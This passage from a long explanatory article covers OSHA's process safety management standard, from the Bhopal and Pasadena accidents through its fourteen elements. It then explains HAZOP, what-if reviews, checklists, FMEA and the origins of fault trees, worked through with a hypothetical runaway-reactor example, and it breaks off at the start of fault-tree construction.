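# Process hazard analysis and the RAGAGEP benchmark in OSHA process safety law, and whether AI risk assessment has an equivalent

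## What is OSHA's process safety standard, and where did it come from?

Process safety management is the work of keeping dangerous chemicals inside the pipes, tanks and reactors that hold them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety, has regulated it since 1992 under the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard, 29 CFR 1910.119. The standard applies to refineries, chemical plants and other workplaces that hold more than a set amount of certain substances. Employers there must carry out a process hazard analysis, a structured study of what could go wrong, using one or more methods that the rule lists. They must also document that their equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP), which engineers outside OSHA write and update. RAGAGEP covers equipment, inspection and testing, while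 the methods for analysing hazards come from the rule's own list.

The rule exists to prevent catastrophic releases. The current text, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations), defines a catastrophic release as "a major uncontrolled emission, fire, or explosion" that involves a highly hazardous chemical and seriously endangers employees in the workplace. The rule covers processes that hold at least a threshold quantity of a listed chemical, such as 100 pounds of phosgene, 1,500 pounds of chlorine, or 10,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia. For flammable gases and the more volatile flammable liquids, the threshold is 10,000 pounds, with some exceptions. The whole amount must be present in one process at one time, so a plant that keeps several small, well-separated stocks can stay outside the rule. OSHA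 recommends this to small firms because keeping less of a chemical in one place limits the size of a possible disaster.

### The accidents

In December 1984 methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. OSHA's *Background* to the final rule puts the deaths at more than 2,000. The agency responded by investigating American producers and users of the same chemical, and it found that its own standards did not address the precautions that prevent a large accidental release. Its standards for toxic substances dealt mainly with routine daily exposure, and those for flammable liquids dealt mainly with equipment specifications. Before OSHA had a process safety rule, its inspectors could cite companies for lacking such precautions only under the "general duty clause" of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a catch-all provision. They had to support those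 citations with industry documents and consensus standards (technical standards that balanced committees write under open procedures).

A second release, at Institute, West Virginia, in August 1985, injured 135 people and killed nobody. It led OSHA to try a programme of special inspections in a small part of the chemical industry. The agency concluded that inspectors had to examine how a plant was managed as well as its physical condition.

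On 23 October 1989, a flammable vapour cloud escaped from the polyethylene plant at the Phillips 66 Houston Chemical Complex in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded. Maintenance was under way at the time. A specialist contractor had begun clearing three of a reactor's six settling legs the day before, according to *Phillips 66, Pasadena, USA. 23rd October 1989*, a summary from HSE, the British safety regulator. The explosions and fire killed 23 workers, injured more than 130 and did nearly three-quarters of a billion dollars of damage, according to OSHA's investigation report, *The Phillips 66 Company Houston Chemical Complex Explosion and Fire*. (OSHA's 1992 preamble gives 24 deaths, but its own investigation and the British account both give 23.) Debris landed as far as six miles away.

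OSHA proposed penalties of nearly $6.4 million against Phillips and a contractor (Oil & Gas Journal, *OSHA to Step Up Process Safety Program*, 1990). Phillips later settled its share for $4 million, then the largest sum anyone had paid the agency, without admitting any violations. Labor Secretary Elizabeth Dole told President Bush that the causes of accidents in the industry included inattention to recognising hazards and poor equipment maintenance. Hazard analysis and equipment maintenance both became elements of the rule.

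### From industry practice to federal law

OSHA did not start from a blank page. By 1990 the industry had produced several frameworks for managing process hazards, all voluntary:

- The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, had published a report on process safety management for its members and ran a programme on emergency response in the communities around their plants.
- The American Institute of Chemical Engineers had set up the Center for Chemical Process Safety in 1985. Its 1989 guidelines described 12 elements of a risk management programme.
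- Organization Resources Counselors (ORC), an industry consulting group, had issued recommendations in December 1988.
- The American Petroleum Institute (API) published Recommended Practice 750, *Management of Process Hazards*, in January 1990. It covered 11 areas.

OSHA's proposal closely resembled the API document. Ozog and Stickles (1991), in *Process Hazard Management Documents, Practices Compared*, traced both to the ORC report and found only one element in the proposal that API had not specifically addressed, the duty to notify and train contractors. This was a notable omission because contractors had been working on the reactor at Pasadena. An oil company witness testified at OSHA's hearings that the two texts were similar and that both would do the job.

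The PSM standard made process safety programmes mandatory. Refineries had been free to adopt Recommended Practice 750 in part, slowly, or never, and practice in 1991 was patchy. Ozog and Stickles, consultants who drew up such programmes for refineries, wrote that companies commonly reviewed the safety of new projects but rarely went back to analyse existing plants. Procedures for controlling changes were often missing, and refresher training for operators was rare. BP estimated that starting a programme at its Marcus Hook refinery would take more than 50,000 hours of labour, with another 22,700 to maintain it, though the consultants put the usual figure at about half that. The standard required employers to finish a quarter of their initial hazard analyses by May 1994 and all of them by May 1997.

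OSHA published its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Covering Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1990) on 17 July 1990, the same month in which an accident at an Arco Chemical plant killed 17 people. The Clean Air Act Amendments became law on 15 November. *Section 304 of the Clean Air Act Amendments* ordered the Secretary of Labor to act against accidental chemical releases that could threaten employees, gave OSHA a year to issue a standard, and listed 14 things that the standard had to contain. After hearings in Washington and Houston and almost 4,000 pages of testimony, OSHA published the final rule on 24 February 1992, about nineteen months after the proposal and about three months after the deadline.

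The order from Congress settled a dispute between OSHA and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews regulations. In September 1990, OMB had objected that OSHA had not considered cheaper alternatives and that the rule's benefits were uncertain. OMB suggested letting each firm use its hazard analysis to decide which of the other requirements it needed, but OSHA replied that Congress had not allowed for this. OMB also wanted the rule to expire after five years if accidents did not fall significantly, and OSHA replied that nothing in the record supported that.

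OSHA's case for the benefits was weaker. It predicted that within five years the rule would cut injuries and illnesses from potentially catastrophic incidents by at least 80 percent. It based this on a similar figure in its analyses of other rules, the agreement of ORC, and some company experience, including a 97.5 percent reduction that it drew from evidence at Air Products and Chemicals. OMB cited a study of a power plant project that had found a 56 percent drop in accidents. OSHA argued that the plant's hazards were lower and its programme narrower, and that a comprehensive rule with the force of law could plausibly make up the difference. That was an assumption, since nobody had yet measured the effect of such a rule.

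Industry mostly welcomed the rule, despite an estimated gross cost of $863.5 million a year for the first five years. The rule required companies to do what their own associations already recommended, and its wording left them a good deal of choice about how to do it.

### The 14 elements

OSHA's proposal had 12 elements, and the final rule added employee participation and trade secrets, for a total of 14. Congress's list also has 14 items, but only by coincidence. Congress counted performing the hazard assessment, responding to its findings and reviewing it periodically as three items, while OSHA combined them into one element. Hot work permits, compliance audits and trade secrets are not on Congress's list.

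| Paragraph | Element | Main duty of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| (c) | Employee participation | Consult workers on the hazard analyses and other elements, and give them access to the results |
| (d) | Process safety information | Compile written records of the chemicals, technology and equipment |
| (e) | Process hazard analysis | Identify, evaluate and control the hazards; revalidate at least every five years |
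| (f) | Operating procedures | Write instructions for each phase of operation; certify them every year |
| (g) | Training | Train operators, with a refresher at least every three years |
| (h) | Contractors | Check their safety record and tell them the hazards |
| (i) | Pre-startup safety review | Confirm that a new or significantly modified facility is ready before chemicals enter |
| (j) | Mechanical integrity | Inspect, test and repair process equipment |
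| (k) | Hot work permit | Issue permits for welding, cutting and similar work on or near the process |
| (l) | Management of change | Review any change, other than like-for-like replacement, before making it |
| (m) | Incident investigation | Start within 48 hours, including for near misses that could have been catastrophic |
| (n) | Emergency planning and response | Keep an emergency action plan for the entire plant |
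| (o) | Compliance audits | Check compliance at least every three years |
| (p) | Trade secrets | Give safety teams the information they need, even if it is secret |

Three of these cover most of the engineering, and they depend on one another. Process safety information comes first, because the employer must finish compiling it before conducting any hazard analysis. This information includes the safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, the consequences of going outside them, the piping and instrument diagrams, and the codes the designers followed.

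Suppose the process safety information gives a maximum pressure for a reactor. The hazard analysis team asks what could push the pressure above that limit and what would stop it, perhaps an alarm and a relief valve that opens to release excess pressure. These devices protect the reactor only if they work, so the standard's mechanical integrity element requires the employer to maintain them. That element covers relief devices, alarms, vessels, piping and pumps whatever the analysis finds, but the analysis shows which of them matter most. If an inspection finds a fault that puts equipment outside acceptable limits, which the process safety information defines, the employer must correct it.

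An error in the first file therefore spreads. A team that works from an old drawing analyses the plant as it used to be, and an inspector with the wrong limit may pass equipment that should fail. Ozog and Stickles called out-of-date drawings the most common deficiency they saw in plants' safety information. The main defence is the management of change element, which requires the employer to update the file whenever a change makes it wrong.

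### A performance standard

A performance standard sets the result a firm must reach and lets the firm choose how to reach it. A prescriptive rule, which the 1990 documents call a "specification standard", fixes the method. A prescriptive rule on relief valves might require a test every twelve months. The PSM standard instead requires employers to test equipment as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice call for, and more often if their own operating experience shows the need. OSHA's *Process Safety Management (PSM); Stakeholder Meeting* (2022) draws the same contrast, describing the standard as "performance-based" and stressing that employers may fit their programmes to their own facilities. The label is a little too simple, since the 48-hour, three-year and five-year limits in the table are prescriptive.

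OSHA's preference for a performance standard goes back to its special inspections of the 1980s. Its report on them concluded that specification standards would not ensure safety in the chemical industry, because they "tend to freeze technology" and might reduce the effort that employers make. Chemical processes also differ so much that one set of instructions could hardly fit them all. However, performance standards are harder to enforce. An inspector can easily check whether a test took place within twelve months, but judging whether a firm tested often enough to meet good practice requires a benchmark other than the firm's own opinion.

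OSHA wrote in 2022 that it had not updated the standard since 1992. A 2013 fertilizer explosion in West, Texas, prompted an executive order and a long list of possible amendments, including one to extend the standard to oil and gas drilling. As of August 2026, the standard still exempts drilling.

### Who inspects, who cites and who judges

OSHA inspects plants, issues citations and proposes penalties. Some states do this themselves under OSHA-approved plans, and OSHA's booklet *Process Safety Management* explains that these states must adopt comparable standards. The Chemical Safety Board, another federal body, reports on the causes of accidents and may propose rules to agencies such as OSHA.

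The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a parallel regulation, the Risk Management Program (RMP) rule (40 CFR Part 68), in 1996 to protect the public and the environment outside the plant. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes the accident prevention duties in the rule's most demanding tier as "fundamentally identical" to the PSM standard. The RMP rule adds other duties, such as analyzing a worst-case release and submitting a risk management plan to the agency.

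When an employer disputes an OSHA citation, an administrative law judge holds a hearing and writes a decision. The judge belongs to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, a three-seat body independent of OSHA. Any commissioner then has thirty days to call the case up for review, according to a 2025 legal commentary on Mondaq. If none does, the judge's decision becomes final, and the losing side has sixty days to take the case to a federal court of appeals.

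The Review Commission needs two members to decide cases. When its new chairman took office in November 2025, it had been without two members for more than two years, and Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Morgan Lewis Partner Sworn in as Safety Review Board Chair* (2025) reported a backlog of at least 30 cases.

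## How does a HAZOP study work?

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is one of the hazard analysis methods listed in the PSM standard. A small team reviews a plant's drawings section by section. For each section, the team states what the equipment should do, then uses guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to ask how it might deviate from that. In *HAZOP failure*, Feltoe (2013) calls HAZOP probably the most widely used technique for identifying hazards in the process industry. He leads HAZOP studies, and most of his paper is about how they go wrong.

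### From ICI to an international standard

HAZOP began at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was building ever larger plants in the early 1960s and struggling to get some of them to run. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls a para-xylene plant that took about three years to reach full capacity and a vinyl acetate plant that ICI abandoned within six months of start-up. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *HAZOP*, a guide for defence engineers, ICI looked at how different parts of the company reviewed their designs and concluded that the results depended too heavily on who sat on the review team. It therefore asked its method study experts, who usually questioned each step of a task to find a better way of doing it, to devise a formal procedure.

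An early version of HAZOP dates from the design of a phenol plant in 1963 or 1964. Three people met three days a week for four months, according to *Safety first* (2016), an article from the Society of Chemical Industry. They first asked what alternatives there were to each part of the design, and later switched to asking how each part could deviate from its purpose. In 1968 Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led a trial of the full method on a boiler plant. Crawley regards these two little-known men as the method's real instigators.

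The method spread after 1974, when an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. H. G. Lawley of ICI published the first paper on it that year, and ICI staff taught the first outside course, which filled up. The Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, issued a guide in 1977. According to Lihou (1990), the guide drew on a report by ICI engineers Knowlton and Shipley. Trevor Kletz, ICI's safety adviser from 1968 to 1982, became the method's best-known advocate, though he did not devise it. His 1983 book grew out of the course notes and put the name HAZOP into print. Until then ICI had called the method "operability studies", which reflects its origin in plants that would not run.

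The current international standard is IEC 61882, *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)*, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. The second edition (2016) replaced one from 2001. Its worked examples now extend well beyond chemicals to a train protection system, emergency planning, and the procedure for sounding a horn in a train yard.

### The procedure

The team works from piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show a plant's pipes, vessels, valves and instruments. The leader divides the diagrams into nodes, each a part of the plant with one definable purpose, such as a vessel, or a pipe and its pump. If the nodes are too large, the team cannot consider everything in them at once, and if they are too small, it repeats the same trivial discussion.

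For each node, someone who knows the design states the design intent, meaning what that part should do, preferably with figures. *Hazard & Operability Studies*, a tutorial from the consultancy Lihoutech, gives the example of a cooling circuit that should continuously circulate water at a specified starting temperature and flow rate. Without the figures, nobody could tell whether a flow was too high.

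The team then combines guide words with parameters, the quantities that describe the process, such as flow, temperature, pressure and level. Each sensible combination is a deviation from the design intent. The usual guide words are these:

| Guide word | Meaning | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No | None of the intent happens | No cooling water flows |
| More | A quantity is too high | The reactor gets too hot |
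| Less | A quantity is too low | The level in a tank falls |
| As well as | Something extra happens | Water leaks into the product |
| Part of | Only some of the intent happens | One of two ingredients arrives |
| Reverse | The opposite happens | Liquid flows back up the feed pipe |
| Other than | Something else happens instead | A tanker delivers the wrong chemical |

IEC 61882 adds guide words for time and sequence, which matter in batch processes, where a step can happen too early or in the wrong order. A team may apply all the guide words to one parameter at a time, or apply one guide word at a time to all the parameters.

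Some combinations of guide word and parameter are meaningless ("reverse temperature"), and a good leader drops them beforehand. Others look odd but turn out to be useful. Crawley describes a 1980s study of drilling on the Clyde offshore platform, where "as well as" led the team to consider erosion at the bends of a two-way pipe for venting gas. The project changed to a single vent line, which he calls the first in the world.

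For each deviation, the team works across a worksheet:

1. **Causes.** What could make this happen? One deviation often has several causes, and each needs its own row, because a safeguard that deals with one may do nothing about another.
2. **Consequences.** What would follow if nothing intervened? Feltoe wants designers to assume at this point that the safeguards have failed.
3. **Existing safeguards.** What would prevent the event or limit its harm?
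4. **Recommendations.** If the safeguards are not good enough, what should someone do about it, and who?

The UK Ministry of Defence fills in a HAZOP worksheet for pumping fuel from a tanker to a ship. It lists three causes of "no flow": a closed valve before the pump, a closed valve after it, and a blockage. A closed valve before the pump can starve it of liquid and damage it, so the Ministry recommends an automatic cut-out for low level or dry running. A closed valve after the pump makes it push against a closed pipe, so the Ministry recommends a checklist of valve positions.

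A HAZOP team decides mostly by judgement whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), the team notes a problem when it thinks the likelihood and consequences together warrant action, and calculates the risk only in the more serious cases. Its main job is to find problems, and it leaves difficult solutions for later to keep the study moving. When it has covered every guide word for a pipe, it highlights that pipe on the drawing and starts on the next. At the end, it reviews the whole drawing for matters that a pipe-by-pipe review would miss, such as start-up, emergency shutdown and the failure of services like electrical power.

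The Department accepts that teams may record only the findings that need attention, but says they should record safeguards even when they make no recommendation. Otherwise an engineer might later remove a valve or an alarm without knowing why it was there.

### The team and the time it takes

The Department suggests a team of five to eight people. For a new chemical plant, the team could include the design, process, electrical and instrument engineers and the future operations manager, led by an independent chairperson with HAZOP experience. An existing plant also needs experienced operators and maintenance staff. Someone present must have the authority to approve expensive changes. A separate person should take the minutes, and Feltoe prefers a young engineer, who can follow the discussion.

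The leader needs to know the HAZOP method better than they know the plant. Crawley thinks leaders should help the team find problems without naming them, even when they have seen the same fault before, because a team loses motivation when the leader supplies the answers. He also wants leaders to watch for the raised eyebrow or quiet "errr" of someone who disagrees but is reluctant to say so.

DOE (2004), a US Department of Energy handbook on hazard analysis under the PSM standard, estimates that a small system needs 8 to 12 hours of preparation, one to three days of meetings and two to six days of writing. A large process needs two to four days of preparation, one to four weeks of meetings and two to six weeks of writing, mostly by the leader and the scribe. With six people in the room, four weeks of full-time meetings would take 24 person-weeks, not counting the time to fix any problems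 found.

### A worked example: the cooled reactor

In an imaginary reactor, reactant A flows steadily from a storage tank into a stirred vessel, where it reacts with the liquid inside and gives off heat. The reaction normally uses up A about as fast as it arrives. Cooling water runs through a jacket around the vessel. A controller adjusts the water valve to hold the temperature at 90°C, and an emergency trip shuts off the feed of A if the temperature reaches 110°C. The vessel also has a relief valve.

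The danger is a runaway reaction. The heat that the jacket can remove rises in a straight line with the difference in temperature between the vessel and the water:

heat removed per minute = UA × (reactor temperature − water temperature)

Here UA is a constant that depends on the jacket's area and on how easily heat passes through its wall. The heat that the reaction produces rises much faster, because chemical reactions speed up roughly exponentially as they get hotter. The University of Michigan's teaching module *Monsanto Runaway Reaction* (2021) describes a reactor that exploded at a Monsanto plant in Illinois in 1969. It ran at 175°C with cooling water at 25°C, and UA was 35.85 kilocalories per minute per degree, so the jacket could remove about 5,400 kilocalories a minute. If the temperature rose by ten degrees, the jacket could remove about 7 percent more heat, but the reaction would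 run about a third faster. Above a certain temperature, the jacket can no longer remove heat as fast as the reaction produces it.

Five rows of the imaginary reactor's worksheet might read as follows:

| Node and deviation | Cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling water line: no flow | The pump stops | The vessel heats up, the reaction runs away and the vessel may burst | Trip at 110°C; relief valve | Add a standby pump and a low-flow alarm |
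| Feed line: more flow | An operator enters too high a rate | The reaction makes more heat than the jacket can remove | Trip at 110°C; relief valve | Fit a restriction that caps the flow |
| Feed line: reverse flow | The feed pump stops while the vessel is under pressure | Reactor liquid reaches the storage tank and reacts there, with no cooling | None | Fit a non-return valve, and a shut-off valve that closes when the pump stops |
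| Reactor: less temperature | The cooling water valve sticks open | The reaction slows and unused A builds up, then reacts all at once when the vessel warms | Relief valve | Stop the feed automatically at low temperature |
| Reactor: more temperature | The temperature sensor sticks at 85°C | The controller cuts the cooling while the vessel heats up, and the reaction runs away | Relief valve | Give the trip its own sensor, and add an alarm for when the two readings differ |

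The last two rows don't list the trip as a safeguard. The trip only stops more A from entering, so it cannot help much when the vessel has been too cold and the dangerous amount is already inside. Without the guide word "less", a team might never have discussed a reactor that was too cold, since cold sounds safe.

The last row shows a design flaw, which is that the controller and the trip share one sensor. If the sensor sticks at 85°C, the controller reacts as though the vessel were too cool and closes the water valve. The real temperature passes 110°C, but the trip still reads 85°C and does nothing. Engineers call this a common cause or common mode failure, because one fault both causes the emergency and disables the main protection against it.

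The flaw is easy to overlook on the drawing, where it appears only as two signal lines leaving the same instrument symbol. The team can find it when filling in the worksheet because they have to ask whether the trip would still work given this particular cause, and the instrument engineer should know. But they could just as easily miss it by copying "trip at 110°C" down the column from the first two rows, where it was correct.

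Computer control makes such sharing more common. The New South Wales Department of Planning warns that one failed input/output card can disable several control and information channels at once. It suggests a separate study of the control computers, known as a CHAZOP, which may lead engineers to install two independent systems or hardwire the most important circuits. A second reactor sensor is cheap, but before making more expensive changes, a company may want to know how often the reactor would run away without them, which a HAZOP does not calculate.

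### What the method presupposes

A HAZOP needs a mostly settled design because its questions are about particular pipes and valves. At the concept stage there is not enough information for one, according to *Effective revalidation of risk assessments* (2024), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre. A study held too early turns into a design review. Feltoe thinks the two cannot be combined, because a design review checks whether the plant will work, while a HAZOP looks for ways it could fail.

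In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026), a safety engineer at MIT, considers this dependence a serious flaw. She argues that by the time a detailed design exists, big changes cost so much that everyone is under pressure not to find big problems. The paper promotes her own method, but the timing problem is real, and practitioners partly concede it. Crawley urges project teams to settle more of the major issues in hazard studies before the HAZOP.

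The method also needs a stated intent, which it generally takes as correct. A deviation is a departure from that intent, so if the designers intended the wrong thing, there may be no deviation to find. Leveson's main example is software, which rarely breaks down as a pump does but can do exactly what its designers intended in a situation where that is unsafe. She writes that before an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, software features the designers had deliberately included made the reaction harder for operators to control. CHAZOP is one attempt to address this problem, though Leveson believes no extension of the traditional methods to software has succeeded in practice.

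Guide words work best on things that people can measure. "More temperature" is clear because temperature has a scale and a limit. Practitioners also apply guide words far more widely, and Crawley's list for drilling includes "no monitoring" and "less communication". These can start a useful conversation, but the team has no number that marks where the deviation begins.

Finally, a HAZOP depends on people who know the plant. The guide words help them remember and imagine, but don't supply knowledge they lack. Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, in *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition*, list the quality of human imagination among the method's remaining challenges. The University of Michigan (2021) describes an accident at T2 Laboratories in Florida in December 2007 that illustrates the problem. An operator could not start the cooling water, and the reactor got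 hotter until a second reaction, in the solvent, ran out of control. Any HAZOP team would have thought of "no cooling water", but a team at T2 could not have written down the full consequences, because nobody had known about the second reaction.

### Weaknesses and remedies

Inaccurate drawings undermine the rest of a HAZOP study. Feltoe will accept a few corrections in red pen, but he thinks the leader should be alarmed if nobody has recently checked the drawings against the plant as built. Visiting the plant before the study helps. Uncontrolled changes to the design after the study make the study of those parts meaningless.

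Feltoe has found two common failures, which are holding the study without a proper design review first and not having enough time. Leaders are often told how many days they have, and engineers who have flown in have already booked their flights home. He rejects quick "mini" HAZOPs and instead recommends studying the most important systems properly and listing the rest, so that managers have to schedule them.

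Long studies are tiring. Crawley has seen a team become mentally fatigued in under five minutes, and he advises stopping at once when this happens, even halfway through a node. The New South Wales Department of Planning recommends half-day sessions where possible, and DOE recommends no more than three days in a row. Feltoe allows longer days, from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. with a break every hour, and encourages jokes because he thinks they help people think laterally.

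Boredom has a similar effect. In the 1980s, according to Crawley, many untrained leaders recited each guide word and parameter in a staccato manner. He prefers leaders to replace "no flow" with questions about what would happen if this pump stopped, then if that valve closed, and then what else could stop the flow. A designer may also answer every question with reasons why the event cannot happen, so Feltoe opens his studies by telling the team that the design is perfect and "now we are going to try to break it". He gives domineering members a job such as taking the minutes.

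When a HAZOP is repeated at every five-year revalidation, the IChemE Safety Centre expects significant findings to decline after two or three rounds. For plants with a good earlier study, it proposes a "Delta HAZOP", which drops the guide words and looks for small changes that have accumulated since. The Centre warns that this is not a HAZOP under IEC 61882, and that a company must check whether its regulator will accept it.

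Even a careful team misses some hazards. Crawley offers a rough model in which some hazards come up twice, under different guide words. If the team misses a hazard with probability F each time, it misses it both times with probability F², so if F is 20 percent, the team misses 4 percent of these hazards. The model is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the two misses are independent. The same people are in the room both times, and if none of them knows about a hazard, they will miss it twice. Crawley also notes that some hazards come up only once.

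Crawley also describes a fault that the drawings could hardly have revealed. A refrigeration unit had a spring-loaded valve for draining oil, but the spring was stronger than the pressure that was supposed to open it, so no oil could drain. The diagram showed only the symbol for a non-return valve. For critical equipment, he recommends adding a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which examines how each component can fail.

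A HAZOP is also weak on combinations of events, because the team considers deviations one at a time. *Addressing Weaknesses in HAZOP Studies*, from Primatech, a consultancy that trains study leaders, lists multiple deviations among the method's many difficulties, along with the false sense of security its tidy structure can give. The Monsanto explosion is an example of the danger of combined events. The reactor's cooling had failed occasionally for years, and technicians had always restored it within about ten minutes, without harm. Then the plant nearly tripled the amount of the main reactant in each batch, from 3.17 to 9.04 kilomoles. The cooling failed again 45 minutes into a batch, and the reactor exploded around midnight. The University of Michigan asks its students to show that neither the larger batch nor the cooling failure alone would have caused the explosion.

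A team that considered "no cooling" with the usual batch, and "more reactant" with the cooling on, could have judged both tolerable. A new study when the plant changed the recipe might have caught the problem, because the team would have asked about a cooling failure with the larger batch. The UK Ministry of Defence points engineers to more detailed techniques for searching for such combinations systematically. One is the fault tree, which starts from the explosion and works backwards.

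## How do what-if reviews, checklists, failure mode analysis and fault trees work?

Besides HAZOP, the PSM standard names what-if reviews, checklists, a combination of the two, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and fault trees. In most of these, a team picks something that could go wrong and works forwards to its consequences, but in a fault tree, the analyst starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) recommends using both directions. Working forwards helps analysts cover the whole range of accidents, and working backwards keeps them focused on the one they most want to prevent.

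The reactor from the HAZOP example is simple enough to show how each method works. It should run at 90°C, and its safeguards are the feed trip and the relief valve. Its hidden flaw is that the feed trip and the cooling controller share a temperature sensor.

### What-if reviews and checklists

What-if reviews and checklists have no clear inventor. Engineers ask "what if" whenever they argue about a design, and a what-if review is an organised version of that. A few people who know the process follow it through the drawings, from raw materials to finished product, and ask whatever questions occur to them. For each question they write down the consequences, the existing safeguards and any recommendation, much as a HAZOP team does.

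In a what-if review of the reactor, someone might ask what would happen if the cooling pump stopped, or if a technician switched off the trip for maintenance and forgot to switch it back on. The method is good at raising questions like the second, which has no obvious place among guide words such as "more flow" and "less temperature" but might occur to anyone who has worked in a plant. It is also quick, and a team can use it when the design is still a sketch. Its weakness is that the team can't tell which questions it forgot. For example, the team may not ask about a stuck sensor if no one in the room has come across one.

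A checklist is a set of questions written in advance from engineering codes, past accidents and the company's own mistakes. The reviewer answers each one yes, no or not applicable. If the list for reactors includes "Does the emergency trip have its own sensor?", a new engineer could find the reactor's flaw in a minute without understanding runaway reactions. If the list lacks that question, the same engineer will probably pass the reactor.

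Checklists therefore suit standard equipment, because most of the accidents it can have are already known. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, the process safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) give the example of a factory-built boiler. They write that the requirements of the National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, typically cover nearly all the ways such a boiler can go wrong. The highest remaining risk is to the operator who lights the burner while standing in front of the furnace, and the remedy is to move the operator's station. Checklists are less useful for a new chemical process, which has no such accident history.

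The combined what-if/checklist method is meant to provide the benefits of both. The team usually brainstorms first and then uses the checklist to find what it missed, because people who start with a list tend to stop when they reach the end of it.

Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that all forward methods carry the danger of "mistaking form for substance", and that the exercise is futile if it becomes a matter of filling in forms. Checklists are probably the most vulnerable, because a reviewer can tick a box without looking at the equipment.

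### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA came from the US military. Rausand and Haugen (2020), in *History of Risk Assessment*, trace it to a 1949 guideline, MIL-P-1629, which they describe as the first draft of a standard for risk and reliability. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, also gives 1949 but notes that authors disagree about both the year and the organisation responsible. Some credit Ford with creating it in 1977, although both Ford and Toyota were using it before then.

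The best-known version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), or MIL-STD-1629A. Its cover lists the documents it replaced, which date from 1974 and 1977, with none from 1949. The "criticality" in its title refers to an added step in which analysts rank each failure by how much it matters. The department withdrew the standard in 1998 without naming a successor, but engineers still use the method widely.

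The analyst lists a system's components and the ways each one can fail, which engineers call failure modes. For each failure mode, the analyst works out the effect on the component's surroundings and then on the whole system. The table below does this for the reactor's cooling water valve.

| Failure mode | Effect on the reactor | How operators could notice | Safeguards that would still help |
|---|---|---|---|
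| Sticks shut | Vessel heats up and the reaction may run away | Temperature reading rises | Trip; relief valve |
| Sticks open | Vessel cools, unused A builds up and may react all at once later | Temperature reading falls | Relief valve |
| Sticks partly open | No effect until the reaction needs more or less cooling, then the temperature drifts | Reading drifts away from 90°C and the controller cannot correct it | Trip, if the vessel gets too hot; relief valve |
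| Leaks to the outside | Less water reaches the jacket | Water on the floor | Trip; relief valve |

Some of these rows repeat what a HAZOP team finds, since "no cooling water" and "valve sticks shut" lead to the same result. The third row is easier to miss in a HAZOP, because nothing has deviated yet. FMEA is also good at finding problems that a drawing doesn't show. In the refrigeration unit Crawley described, the oil pressure could not open a valve because its spring was too strong. An analyst who considered the mode "fails to open" would have had to find out what opened the valve.

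Analysts can add probabilities to a failure mode analysis. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of two amplifiers that work side by side, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If every failure of either amplifier stopped the system, the system would have about a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing. However, 90 percent of the failures disable one amplifier while the other keeps working. Another 5 percent are short circuits, which bring down the whole system, and the analyst cautiously assumes the same of the last 5 percent, a mixture of 28 other modes. Only a tenth of the failures then count, so the estimate drops to 2 in 10,000. The method is useful partly because it separates the failures that matter from the many that do not.

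FMEA's main weakness is that it considers only one failure at a time. For the reactor's relief valve, an analyst will write that failing to open has no effect, because the vessel is not under excessive pressure at that moment. This is true but not very helpful, because the valve matters only when something else has already gone wrong.

Analysts can extend the method to pairs of failures. Stamatelatos and colleagues do this for a fuel system with four valves, each of which can stick open or closed, in a table of eight rows and eight columns. But the number of pairs grows quickly. A system of 100 components with three failure modes each has 300 single failures and 44,550 pairs of failures in different components, and an analyst who checked them all would still have left out every combination of three. A more practical approach is to start with the accident and look only for the combinations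 that could cause it.

### Where fault trees came from

The US Air Force wanted to know how likely a Minuteman nuclear missile was to launch by accident, which it could not learn by counting past accidents. Boeing's 1963 *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with the solution, fault tree analysis, in a safety study of the launch control system dated 15 September 1962. Ericson (1999), in a history of the method, credits H. Watson of Bell, working with A. Mearns, and dates their work to about 1961.

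Under Boeing's plan, seven companies each drew fault trees for the equipment they supplied, and one contractor combined these into trees for the whole weapon. The aims were to calculate the probabilities of an inadvertent launch and a faulty launch, identify the failures that contributed too much to those probabilities, and recommend changes.

Other industries took up fault trees at different speeds. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, NASA calculated the probability of sending astronauts to the Moon and bringing them back early in the Apollo programme, and found it unacceptably low. The result discouraged NASA from doing more such calculations, and it relied on FMEA and other methods without probabilities until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Meanwhile, the nuclear industry's regulator produced the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson, Raman and colleagues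 (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the first large-scale use of fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. The regulator also published the first edition of the *Fault Tree Handbook*, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), which became the standard reference.

### How to build a fault tree

The analyst first defines one unwanted event, the top event. It has to be specific. For the reactor, "the vessel bursts after losing its cooling" is suitable, but "something goes wrong with the reactor" is too vague to be useful. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a surprising number of analyses go wrong at this step because the analyst never checked the definition with the decision maker.

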